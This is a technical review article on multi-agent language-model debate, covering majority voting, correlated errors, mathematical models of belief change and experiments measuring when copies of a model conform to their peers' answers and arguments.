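# Conformity and shared errors in multi-agent language model debate

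## How multi-agent debate works and why redundancy needs independence

In multi-agent debate, several agents, each a running copy of a language model (the kind of text-predicting program behind ChatGPT), answer the same question. They then read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds, and the group's answer is the one most of them end up giving. Researchers took up the method in 2023 because it promised better answers without retraining the model. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) gathered 141 studies of it in searches that ended in July 2025 and found no agreed definition in the field. The paper defines it as a process in which two or more agents work on the same task and can put opposing arguments to each other over several rounds. This excludes a single agent reviewing its own work, one-way feedback, and assembly lines in which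 each agent handles a different part of the job.

The agents usually agree by the end of a debate. How much their agreement supports their answer depends on how they came to agree. This is easiest to see by following one question through the procedure.

### One question from start to finish

In a made-up school problem, a tank holds 200 litres of water. A fifth of the water leaks out on Monday, and a quarter of what remains leaks out on Tuesday. How much is left? Monday's leak takes 40 litres and leaves 160. Tuesday's takes a quarter of 160, or 40 litres, and leaves 120. A hasty reader calculates Tuesday's quarter from the full tank, subtracts 50 from 160 and gets 110.

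Three agents, all copies of one model, begin with a blind round, in which each answers before seeing anything from the others. Their answers can differ because the model usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose agents A and C write out the correct steps and reach 120, while agent B follows the hasty reading and reaches 110.

The software that runs the debate then sends each agent a message with the question, the agent's own previous response and the responses of its peers (the other agents), and asks for a final answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) used this form of message for three copies of a model, with three rounds after the blind one. In the example, B reads two worked solutions that take a quarter of 160, finds its slip and changes its answer to 120. A change from wrong to right is called a beneficial flip. If there is another round, the agents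 read the revised answers and may revise again. After the last round, the software counts the answers, and 120 wins by three votes to none.

If the blind round goes worse, B and C both reach 110 and only A reaches the correct answer, 120. A may keep its answer and show the other two their mistake. Or A may read two confident solutions that subtract 50 litres and switch to 110, which is a harmful flip. The vote is then three to none for a wrong answer, the same count as in the run that ended correctly.

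Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, wrote the procedure down in a form that makes its parts easy to separate. Let x be the question, yᵢ(t) the answer of agent i after round t, and N(i) the set of agents whose answers agent i can read, itself included. The blind round gives yᵢ(0). Each later round gives

yᵢ(t) = D(x; the answers yⱼ(t − 1) of all agents j in N(i)),

where D stands for one round of reading and revising. After T rounds a majority vote over the answers yᵢ(T) settles the matter. If T = 0, nobody reads anybody and what remains is a plain vote over separate answers. That plain vote is independent sampling, also known as self-consistency when all the answers come from one model, and it is the natural yardstick for debate: any benefit or harm from the discussion has to arise between the blind round and the count.

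The details vary between studies. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, used seven different models to judge whether pieces of computer code were correct. Each model saw its six peers' verdicts, unnamed and in shuffled order, with at most 400 characters of reasoning from each peer. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave three agents logic puzzles in which each character is a truth-teller, a liar or a spy, who may lie or tell the truth. The agents took turns arguing about one character at a time, and after each discussion every agent decided whether to change its label for that character. At the end, the agents voted on each character separately, and a supervising model broke ties.

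### Who reads whom

Of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues counted in their 141 studies, 72.2% have every agent read every other agent's responses. This takes a lot of computation, since each of N agents reads N − 1 responses in every round, which comes to twenty responses a round for five agents. In a ring, each agent reads only its predecessor's response, so five agents read five in total. Sparse layouts lie in between and let each agent read the responses of a few peers.

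Other designs use a central agent to combine the responses into one, so the group depends heavily on that agent. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compares five designs, including a hub-and-spoke design in which the hub's answer typically dominates the final vote, though the spokes vote too.

Independence also depends on when agents answer. In 47.0% of the surveyed designs several agents answer at once, and in 42.4% they speak one after another. If agents speak in sequence from the start, only the first answers without having read another agent's answer, so the group starts with one independent opinion, however many agents it has.

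### Where the method came from

The procedure goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li, Torralba and colleagues, 2023), which tested a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, mostly with three agents and two rounds. Debate raised accuracy from 67% to about 82% on arithmetic expressions, from 77% to 85% on GSM8K (school word problems), and from about 64% to 71% on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam). These large gains explain much of the interest that followed, but they are gains over one agent answering alone, for a model that newer ones have long since overtaken. Choi and colleagues later traced most of the advantage of debate to the vote. Du and colleagues also observed groups that converged on a wrong answer.

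Multi-agent debate as described here differs from the debate that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems, in which two debaters argue against each other and a judge decides who has won. In multi-agent debate, the agents cooperate, none has to defend an assigned side, and their own final answers determine the result.

### Why repeated work catches errors

People have long guarded against mistakes by doing the same job more than once, as when two clerks add up the same column or two laboratories run the same experiment. The second attempt is unlikely to repeat a slip made in the first, so a mistake usually shows up as a disagreement. A third attempt can then settle which of the two was wrong.

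The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, put this reasoning into a theorem in 1785. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and suppose that their errors are statistically independent, which means that one agent's error does not make another's more likely. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 38.4%, where the factor 3 counts the agents who could be the odd one out. The majority is right in both cases, hence

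0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 89.6%.

If each agent is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three agents is right 89.6% of the time. Accuracy rises to 94.2% with five agents and 98.8% with eleven, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

The theorem assumes that each voter is right more than half the time and that the votes are independent. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 35.2%, so the vote is less accurate than a single agent. The independence assumption is much easier to violate without noticing.

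### Agents that never talk can still err together

Agents that do not communicate may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats the opposite assumption as a standard mistake. Voters who never influence each other may have read the same misleading evidence or learned the same faulty method, which makes their errors coincide. In the tank example, if a model tends to misread "a quarter of what remains", two copies working separately are both likely to subtract 50 litres and report 110. Their agreement would add almost nothing to what we would learn from one copy.

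Software engineers first saw this in programs written by people. In an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986, 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same missile-warning program from the same specification, without talking to each other. The programs failed on the same test cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, as in the tank problem.

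Redundancy still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 of the million cases, and groups of three that voted failed on an average of 131, a cut of about two thirds. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, a group of three would have failed on less than one case on average, so nearly all of the groups' failures were due to correlation between the programs' failures.

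The gain from majority voting depends on how difficulty is spread across the questions. For example, three agents might each be right 80% of the time on average, but 95% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, which contain a trap. Even if the agents never communicate and their errors on any given question are independent, the majority is right 99.3% of the time on the ordinary questions and 10.4% of the time on the trap questions, or 81.5% overall. If all the questions were equally hard, the majority would be right 89.6% of the time, so the trap questions remove most of the gain from voting.

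The table compares this case with full independence and with three agents that all repeat one answer. It assumes each question has only one tempting wrong answer, so agents that err agree with each other. The last column shows how many independent voters the three agents are equivalent to, using a formula from Batra and colleagues, 3 / (1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right.

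| Three agents, each right 80% of the time | Majority is right | All three agree | Answer is right when all three agree | Effective voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 89.6% | 52.0% | 98.5% | 3 |
| No communication, shared traps | 81.5% | 79.0% | 87.0% | 1.4 |
| One answer, repeated three times | 80.0% | 100% | 80.0% | 1 |

Agreement becomes more common with each row down the table, but it is weaker evidence that the answer is right. A user who sees three matching answers and assumes they are independent will be 98.5% confident in them, when the right figure could be as low as 80%. The lower rows may apply to language models even before any discussion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

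### What discussion does to the count

Discussion is another way for agents to lose independence, because they influence each other. It may still be worthwhile, because without it an agent that alone has noticed something important has only one vote, like every other agent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, use a mathematical model to show that talking before a vote can repair this kind of failure, although they also identify four systematic exceptions in which it makes the majority less reliable. The benefit depends on the members having different things to tell each other, and copies of one model that have read the same documents have few. According to *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), such agents can point out details that others overlooked and average out random slips, but discussion cannot supply a missing source or give them independent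 knowledge.

Batra and colleagues tested whether three agents that agree after a debate provide three pieces of evidence or one decision copied through a network. On questions where the blind answers had differed, three agents were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, which is close to the bottom row of the table. When each agent instead reconsidered its own answer for twelve rounds without seeing the others, the three were equivalent to between 1.70 and 2.10 independent voters. The experiment covered three fairly small models and one layout, in which every agent reads all the others, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

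The question has become more pressing now that people give research problems to teams of agents, because these problems have no answer key and repeated work is one of the few checks available. Suppose three agents analyse the same medical dataset, in which one hospital recorded body weight in pounds but the documentation lists all weights in kilograms. Two agents trust the documentation. The third happens to plot the weights, sees that one hospital's patients are implausibly heavy, and gets a different result. If the agents worked separately, their supervisor receives two matching results and one that differs, and has a reason to look at the data again. If they compare notes halfway through, the third agent may convince the others. It may also decide that two colleagues are unlikely to be wrong and drop the correction, in which case the supervisor receives three matching but wrong results.

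## How a round of debate changes what agents believe

Whether the third analyst keeps its correction depends on how much a colleague's answer shifts its own. Several researchers have modeled this mathematically, and their results seem to conflict. In one model, debate leaves accuracy unchanged on average. In another it is more accurate than the vote, and in two more it can turn an error that the agents share into a consensus. In these models, an agent's belief in an answer is the probability that it would give that answer, which anyone can estimate by running the agent many times.

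### A model that only counts answers

Choi and colleagues proposed the simplest account. Suppose a question has K possible answers, as in a multiple-choice exam. After round t, agent i has a positive weight αᵢₖ(t) on each answer k. To answer, it first draws a list of K probabilities, θᵢ, from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard way of generating random lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. On average the list matches each weight's share of the total, and it usually comes closer the larger the total is. The agent then draws its answer yᵢ(t) using the probabilities in θᵢ. The first draw stands for the model's uncertainty about the question and the second for the randomness in how it picks words. Averaged over both, agent i gives answer k with probability

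αᵢₖ(t) / Sᵢ(t),

where Sᵢ(t) is the sum of the agent's weights over all K answers. The agent's belief in the right answer, pᵢ(t), is this fraction for the right answer.

In each round the agent reads the previous answers of everyone in N(i), its own included. Let cᵢₖ(t) be the number of them that chose answer k. The agent adds these counts to its weights:

αᵢₖ(t) = αᵢₖ(t − 1) + cᵢₖ(t).

Every answer the agent reads adds one to the weight on that answer, whoever gave it and whether or not it is right. The total weight Sᵢ measures how firmly the agent holds its belief. If the weights are 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, reading the wrong answer once lowers the agent's belief in the right answer from 0.6 to 0.5. If they are 300 and 200, it lowers that belief only to 0.599.

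### Why expected belief stays the same

Take one agent before a round. Call its total weight S and its belief in the right answer p, so its weight on the right answer is S·p. It reads n answers, of which C are right. Its new belief is

(S·p + C) / (S + n).

Only C is random. Each agent j that it reads is right with probability pⱼ, so the expected value of C is the sum of these probabilities, or n times their average. If that average equals p, the expected value of C is n·p, and the expected new belief is

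(S·p + n·p) / (S + n) = p.

As long as the condition holds, the same step applies to every later round, so the expected belief stays at its starting value. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where any one bet may raise or lower the amount, but the expected amount after the bet equals the amount before it.

The condition holds when the answers an agent reads come from agents whose average belief equals its own. Copies of one model that all read each other meet it because they start with the same weights and see the same answers, so they end the round with the same weights. The condition can fail in a ring of four copies where each reads itself and its two neighbors. Suppose each copy starts with a weight of 1 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one, and only agent 1 answers correctly. After the round, agents 1, 2 and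 4 have a belief of 2/5 in the right answer. Agent 3, opposite agent 1, never saw the right answer and has a belief of 1/5. The three agents that agent 3 reads have an average belief of 1/3, so its belief should rise in the next round. The average belief across the whole ring is still expected to stay the same, because every agent has the same number of readers.

Mixed teams behave similarly. Choi and colleagues show that if everyone reads everyone and all agents have the same total weight, the group's average belief is a martingale even though individual beliefs are not. Two agents with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 and a total weight of 5 each are expected to move to 0.74 and 0.46, which still average 0.6. If the better agent has a total weight of 10, the expected beliefs are 0.77 and 0.46, and the average rises slightly, to 0.61. Giving more influence to agents whose confidence is well founded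 is therefore one way for debate to raise the average belief. Shu cites a 2026 analysis by Zhu and colleagues that attributes the weakness of plain debate partly to poorly calibrated confidence.

### Five agents and one round

Suppose five copies of a model all read each other's answers. Each starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a single wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. After the blind round, every agent adds 1 to the matching weight for each of the five answers. If three of the answers are right, the weights become 6 and 4 and the belief stays at 0.6. If only one is right, they become 4 and 6 and the belief drops to 0.4.

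| Right answers in the blind round | Chance of this | Belief of every agent afterwards | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 | 94.2% |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.6 | 66.7% |

The average belief is still 0.6, as the theorem requires, but the vote has become slightly less accurate. Before the agents talk, at least three of the five blind answers are right 68.3% of the time, so the majority is too. This drops to 66.7% after one round and 66.2% after two. The vote gets worse because all five agents now share one belief, which is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the vote's accuracy by 26 points, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers it by 37.

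Choi and colleagues prove that in this model the blind vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided the right answer is the single most likely one. This condition is weaker than the one in Condorcet's theorem, which needs voters who are right more than half the time, because errors can be spread over several wrong answers. Choi and colleagues' guarantee holds only when the number of agents exceeds K/Δ², where K is the number of answer options and Δ is the right answer's lead over the runner-up. With four options and a lead of 0.2, that means more than 100 agents, so the guarantee does not cover a team of five.

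### The check against measured accuracy

Choi and colleagues tested the theorem on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, in teams of five copies of the same model. They measured the agents' average individual accuracy, before any vote, over five rounds on seven benchmarks and described the curves as essentially flat.

Qwen's accuracy moved by about a point or less between the first and fifth recorded rounds on four benchmarks (medical questions, sentence completion, common sense and judging which of two texts is more helpful). It fell on the other three, from 54.0% to 49.4% on arithmetic, from 77.4% to 72.9% on the school word problems of GSM8K, and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. Llama's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 63.4% to 69.8% between the first two recorded rounds.

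The record also seems to start too late. Qwen agents got 81.4% of the arithmetic questions right working alone, but only 54.0% in the first recorded round of debate. The two figures should be close if the agents answered that round before seeing each other's answers. More likely, they had already read each other's answers once, in which case the record leaves out the largest change in accuracy, which was a large drop.

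In a second, more direct test, on the formal logic questions, the researchers reran each of three rounds five times from the same starting point and compared the average accuracy afterwards with the accuracy before. In both models, the two differed by at most 2.3 points. The test used a sparse layout, in which agents do not read everybody. The theorem does not cover individual agents in that layout, but the average over a ring, which the test measured, should stay constant.

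Even constant average accuracy would not confirm the counting model, because other processes can produce it. For example, if each agent copies the answer of a randomly chosen group member, possibly itself, each copy is as likely to be right as the group was before, so expected accuracy stays constant. But these agents end up unanimous. If they started at 0.6 accuracy, they are unanimously right 60% of the time, while a blind vote would have been right 68.3% of the time. Any process that keeps average accuracy constant and ends in unanimity has the same result, because the vote is no more accurate than a single agent once all the agents give the same answer.

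The counting model does not produce this kind of unanimity. In the five-agent example, two agents disagree 48% of the time in the blind round and 45.6% after one round of reading. The figure never drops below about 42%, however many rounds follow, because each round adds five answers to a growing total and so changes the agents' beliefs less. Real groups agree much faster, so the model probably describes their average accuracy better than their convergence.

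### What the count leaves out

The agents in these experiments read their peers' full reasoning, not a tally of answers. In the tank problem, a solution that shows why Tuesday's quarter applies to 160 litres should persuade an agent more than a bare "120" or a muddled solution that arrives at 110. The counting model gives all three the same weight, adding one to the count for whichever answer each supports.

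Suppose instead that a right answer adds 2 to its weight, because the argument for it tends to be more convincing, while a wrong answer still adds 1. In the five-agent example, the average belief in the right answer then rises from 0.60 to about 0.68 in one round, and the vote after that round is right 78.7% of the time. If wrong answers were more persuasive than right ones, the effect would be the opposite.

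Choi and colleagues used the answer key to freeze any agent that had given a right answer, so that it kept that answer for the rest of the debate while the others could still change. Across seven benchmarks, the average accuracy of Qwen teams that debated for five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. In practice, nobody has the answer key. When the researchers instead froze agents that agreed with the previous round's majority, the average was 75.2%, still below the 76.9% of a blind vote without debate.

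### Repeated answers and shared misconceptions

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) models the content that the counting model omits. In this account, an agent first infers a "latent concept", roughly a way of understanding the question, and then answers on that basis. The agent treats the other agents' responses as evidence about which concept is right. It multiplies the probabilities of all these responses under each concept, so evidence for the same concept compounds.

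If the tank problem has only two concepts, a quarter of what remains (right) and a quarter of the full tank (wrong), the rule becomes a multiplication of odds. It starts with the agent's odds on the right concept given the question alone. For each response the agent reads, the rule multiplies those odds by the response's probability under the right concept divided by its probability under the wrong one.

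Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.6 in the right concept, or odds of 3 to 2, and each worked solution is three times as likely under the concept it uses as under the other. Reading one solution based on the wrong concept lowers the belief to 0.33, two lower it to 0.14, and four lower it to 0.02. In the counting model, an agent that starts with weights of 3 and 2 still has a belief of 0.33 after reading four wrong answers.

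Repetition is therefore very powerful here, and three of the paper's theorems follow this thread:

- If all agents are copies of one model, the chance that a round changes the concept they find most likely goes to zero as the number of agents grows.
- If enough of the responses point to the same concept, that concept alone determines what an agent says next. The other responses no longer matter, and neither does the question.
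- If some agents share a misconception, the group's average accuracy at the end of the debate falls with each additional agent that shares it. A misconception here means that an agent finds a particular wrong concept the better explanation for more than half of the questions that really come from the right one.

Estornell and Liu add that adding more agents is unlikely to correct a shared misconception, because models trained on largely the same data tend to have the same misconceptions.

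The researchers also tested how readily agents follow a majority. They showed an agent eleven responses to a question, some supporting a randomly chosen answer and the rest supporting another, and then asked for its own answer. The agent was more likely to give the chosen answer when more responses supported it. The answer's correctness cannot explain this trend, because the choice was random. In actual debates on three of four benchmarks, debate improved less on a single model when the opening responses were more similar. The exception was arithmetic, where the similarity measure, which compares numerical representations of the texts, has little meaning.

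The first two theorems apply to very large numbers of agents, whereas most debates have between three and ten. They also assume that the agent treats each response as independent evidence. An agent that allowed for the errors that copies of a model share would be less easily swayed by the others.

### When debate should beat the vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, used the same multiplying rule and reached the opposite conclusion. They studied agents that act as judges, for example by deciding which of two texts is better, and set out conditions under which the vote after a debate is more accurate than the blind vote. An agent that has the true concept must be more likely to answer correctly than one with any other concept. The question must be more probable under the true concept than under any rival. No agent may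 rule a concept out from the start, and the responses must be independent of each other once the concept is given. Finally, at least one response in the blind round must fit the true concept better than it fits any other, because correct reasoning is supposed to spread from that response.

The proof has two weak points. One is its claim that any round with one such response moves beliefs toward the truth, which the multiplying rule does not guarantee. In the tank example, suppose agent A understands the question correctly while B and C do not. A's solution multiplies the odds of 3 to 2 by 3, and the other two solutions each divide them by 3, which leaves 1 to 2. The belief drops from 0.6 to 0.33 even though A understood the question correctly.

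The other problem is the comparison with the vote. The proof shows that the average agent improves from round to round, but it assumes that the blind vote is at most negligibly better than the average blind agent. Voting is useful because it can be more accurate than a single agent. In the five-agent example, the blind vote is right 68.3% of the time and each agent 60% of the time. The average agent may therefore improve and still be less accurate than the blind vote.

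Hu and colleagues had seven copies of a model debate for up to ten rounds and compared the result with a vote over seven independent answers, which takes much less computation. Across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, debate scored higher than the vote in 15, lower in six and the same in one. Most of the differences were smaller than the reported uncertainty. Debate's largest gain over the vote was 4.1 points, and its largest loss was 7.8 points.

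They also counted how many of the seven judges were right in each round on the JudgeBench benchmark. The counts were spread out at the start, but by the second round most groups had either seven right judges or none. Some of the groups that ended with none presumably began with one or two right judges, who then switched to a wrong answer.

### How a small lean becomes a consensus

The models so far ask whether agents find the truth. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, asked what happens to a slight preference that has nothing to do with truth, and borrowed the mathematics from the physics of magnets. Each agent chooses between two options, scored +1 and −1. The average score m runs from −1 to 1, and the share of agents choosing the first option is (1 + m)/2. In slightly simplified form, the average changes from round to round as

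m(t + 1) = tanh[(λ·z·m(t) + h) / T] + noise.

Here z is the number of peers each agent reads, and λ is the agent's conformity, or how strongly one peer's choice moves it. The agent's own lean is h, which in the full model combines a tendency toward the right answer with a bias. T is the temperature, which controls how random a language model's choices are. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and 1. The noise arises because the group is small.

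The group's behaviour depends on whether λ·z/T is above or below about 1. Suppose h/T is 0.05, so an agent on its own picks the favoured option 52.5% of the time. Ignoring noise, the group settles at 55% if λ·z/T is 0.5. If it is 2, the share rises from 52.5% to 57%, 67%, 81%, 93%, 97% and then 98%, so nearly all the agents end up choosing the same option even though none has a strong preference of its own.

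In a very large group the change from one behaviour to the other would be abrupt, which physicists call a phase transition. In groups of three to ten, chance fluctuations blur it into a gradual rise. Larger groups also cross the threshold more easily, because the equation adds up the push from every peer, so z grows with the number of peers. If an agent responded instead to the proportion of its peers on each side, as in the standard physics model from which Okawa starts, the threshold would not depend on group size.

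The experiments used questions without a right answer, such as choosing between two symbols or deciding whether Jane or John should get a task. At low temperatures, a slight preference that the researcher had added to the model grew into near-total agreement within a few rounds. Letting each agent read fewer peers weakened the effect. Similarly, in more practical tasks, ten agents drawing up investment portfolios moved together toward American stocks, and six copies of GPT-3.5 judging pairs of responses came to favour those written by GPT-3.5. In both cases the bias was stronger and performance was worse at low temperatures, although investment returns were measured over only about five weeks.

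Some of this agreement may not come from conformity. Okawa's estimate of λ from the debates about Jane and John was positive for Llama and highest for DeepSeek, but negative for the GPT models. At a low temperature, an agent with a slight preference makes the same choice nearly every time even alone, so copies can agree without influencing each other.

Teams that mixed models agreed less than teams of identical models. With three copies of GPT-4.1, Llama or DeepSeek, the final average score ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 depending on the added preference. With one agent from each model, it ranged from −0.5 to 0.2. In the equation, a mixed team's curve is the average of several different S-curves, which is flatter than any one of them. Mixing models can also cause a group to settle at partial agreement. Mixing temperatures among copies of one model was enough to reduce bias and improve performance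 in the investment and judging tasks.

### The assumption that divides the theories

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, concluded that the neutral result is compatible with that of Hu and colleagues. They argue that debate is neutral when agents are symmetric and helps when something breaks the symmetry. The simplest case is one correct response that the other agents can build on.

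A correct response is not enough by itself, though. In the five-agent example, at least one blind answer is right 99% of the time, but the expected belief still does not move. The theories differ in what they assume happens when an agent reads an answer. Choi and colleagues assume that right and wrong answers alike count in proportion to their share of the group. Hu and colleagues assume that every agent sees the question itself as favouring the true concept. A shared misconception, as Estornell and Liu define it, reverses that assumption for more than half of the questions.

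Under the multiplying rule, debate can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the agents lean toward the right concept. With the numbers from the tank problem, three agents who each lean 3 to 2 toward the right concept are right 64.8% of the time in a blind vote and 68.5% of the time in a vote after one round of debate. The gain comes from each agent applying its lean again on top of what it has read. If the question misleads the agents so that they lean 3 to 2 toward the wrong concept, and nothing else changes, the blind vote is right 35.2% of the time and the vote after one round 31.5%. Above its threshold, the equation from physics also magnifies both a bias and a lean toward the right answer.

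## Second thoughts, peer answers and peer arguments as causes of a changed answer

In the theories so far, an agent's belief changes because the agent reads other answers. Real agents also change their answers when they have nothing new to read. In the tank problem, agent B went from 110 to 120 after reading two correct solutions. The transcript doesn't show whether the solutions convinced it, because the message that delivered them also asked B to answer again, and B might have avoided its mistake on a second attempt without any help.

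Researchers can separate these causes by running the second round three times from the same starting point, with a different message each time. The first message contains only the question, B's earlier answer and a request to reconsider. The second also lists the peers' answers, and the third adds the peers' reasoning. If B switches to 120 after the first message, it did not need to see its peers' answers or reasoning to switch. If it keeps 110 after the first and switches after the second, seeing "120" twice was enough. If it switches only after the third, the peers' reasoning caused the switch.

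### Five copies of GPT-4o on disputed questions

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran this comparison with five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a blind round, the agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and disagreed on 1,048 of them. Eight of these lacked second-round records. On the other 1,040, every agent received each of the three messages in a separate run, which gives 5,200 agent-question pairs.

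On MMLU-Pro, agents changed 37.0% of their answers without seeing their peers' responses, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also read the reasoning. On 105 disputed questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three figures were 39.2%, 46.5% and 51.1%. Seeing peers' responses therefore added 10 to 14 percentage points on MMLU-Pro to a rate that was already high.

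The next table groups the 5,200 cases by the first message that was enough to change the answer. The second and third rows count only changes to an answer that a peer had given.

| What it took to change the answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second look without peers | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing the peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
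| Reading the peers' reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other patterns | 143 | | | |
| No change after any message | 1,687 | | | |

The second row shows conformity in the strict sense, where an agent keeps its answer on a second look without peers but switches to a peer's answer after seeing it. This happened in 29.3% of the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer on the second look. Counting every change made after the peers' answers appeared as conformity would give 2,436 cases, about two and a half times as many. In 1,342 of those, the agent also changed its answer on the second look, though not always to the same one.

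The separation is imperfect because each agent had only one second look without peers. An agent that kept its answer then might have changed it on another try, so some of the 960 would probably have changed even without peers. Even at temperature zero, three identical blind runs on GPQA-Diamond gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons. The wording of the request also matters: on all 198 questions in that set, asking agents to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while asking them to reconsider changed 16.7%, perhaps because "reconsider" suggests that something is wrong.

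### Corrections need a correct peer

Among the conforming agents, beneficial flips (349) slightly outnumbered harmful ones (295). These counts understate how readily agents accept a correction, because many agents had no correct peer answer to adopt. Of the 1,811 wrong answers that remained after a second look, 891 came from agents with no correct peers, and only 205 from agents whose peers were mostly correct.

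Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that started right with agents that started wrong but had at least one correct peer. All of these agents had kept their answer on the second look. They sorted both groups by how many of the four peers shared the agent's answer.

| Peers who share the agent's answer | Right agent adopts a wrong answer (answers only) | Same, with reasoning | Wrong agent adopts the right answer (answers only) | Same, with reasoning |
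|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

After an adjustment that gives both groups the same mix of support, wrong agents moved to the right answer about 8 to 9 points more often than right agents moved to a wrong one. But in the top row, where one agent was right and all four peers were wrong, the right agent gave up its answer in 94 of 98 cases after reading their reasoning. That agent was in the same position as the analyst who alone noticed the weights in pounds. Most copies of the model get these questions wrong, so the lone agent was probably less sure of its answer than usual.

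A further experiment used 250 questions and, for each, one agent that had answered wrongly and stuck to its answer. The researchers showed each agent four versions of its peers' answers, without reasoning, in which zero, one, two or three of the four peers were correct. When no peer was correct, three gave the same wrong answer and the fourth gave a different wrong one, and 5.6% of agents ended up right. When the fourth peer gave the right answer instead, accuracy rose to 14.0%. It was 61.2% with two correct peers and 89.2% with three.

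A single correct answer thus had little effect against three matching wrong ones. This counts against the idea that truth spreads from one correct response, although a bare answer gives an agent little to check. The results were more hopeful when the answers were evenly split. Agents that had all started wrong still picked the right answer more often than not, even though counting the answers gave them no guidance.

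### The group's vote

On the disputed questions, the average agent's accuracy rose from 36.9% in the blind round to 42.2% after a second look, 44.5% after seeing the peers' answers and 45.9% after reading their reasoning. But the majority vote was no more accurate with the peers' answers or reasoning than after a second look alone. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 76.22% of the time in the blind round, 77.35% after a second look without peers, 77.18% with the peers' answers and 77.35% with their reasoning. Compared with the second look, the peers' reasoning turned 107 wrong majorities right and 107 right ones wrong. It also took 57% more tokens, 7,019 per question instead of 4,469.

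Gains in individual accuracy can fail to improve the majority vote because many of them come from agents switching to an answer that already had a majority. If three of five agents are right and the other two then adopt their answer, average accuracy on that question rises from 60% to 100%, but the majority answer stays the same.

### What an argument adds to an answer

The peers' reasoning changed 487 answers that had stayed the same both after a second look and after the agents saw the peers' answers without reasoning. Slightly more of these changes were harmful than beneficial. To test how persuasive a bad argument can be, Hao and colleagues had a single peer present the same wrong answer in four ways across 500 cases. The message told each agent that its earlier answer was the correct option.

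| What the peer sent | GPT-4o adopts it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The same, with a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The same, with generic text that never addresses the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The same, with a plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The levels for GPT-4o are too high to represent ordinary debate because the researchers drew the cases from questions on which peers' reasoning had apparently already misled it. In 193 cases, the agent's real blind answer was the same error that the peer offered, regardless of what the message stated. The differences between the rows are more informative. A wrong argument tailored to the question made all three models switch more often than padding did. Padding by itself made GPT-4o more likely to switch and DeepSeek less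 likely. The tailored arguments were also longer, so length may explain part of their effect.

Batra and colleagues used the probabilities that a model assigns to each option to measure how far a message shifts it toward a peer's answer. In Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, seeing only the peers' final answers multiplied the odds of the peer's answer against the agent's own by about 1.8. Seeing only the peers' reasoning, with the final line removed, multiplied them by about 3.7, which the researchers report as 69% of the combined effect on a logarithmic scale. That share does not separate the effect of the argument from that of the answer, since a worked solution usually reveals its answer before the last line.

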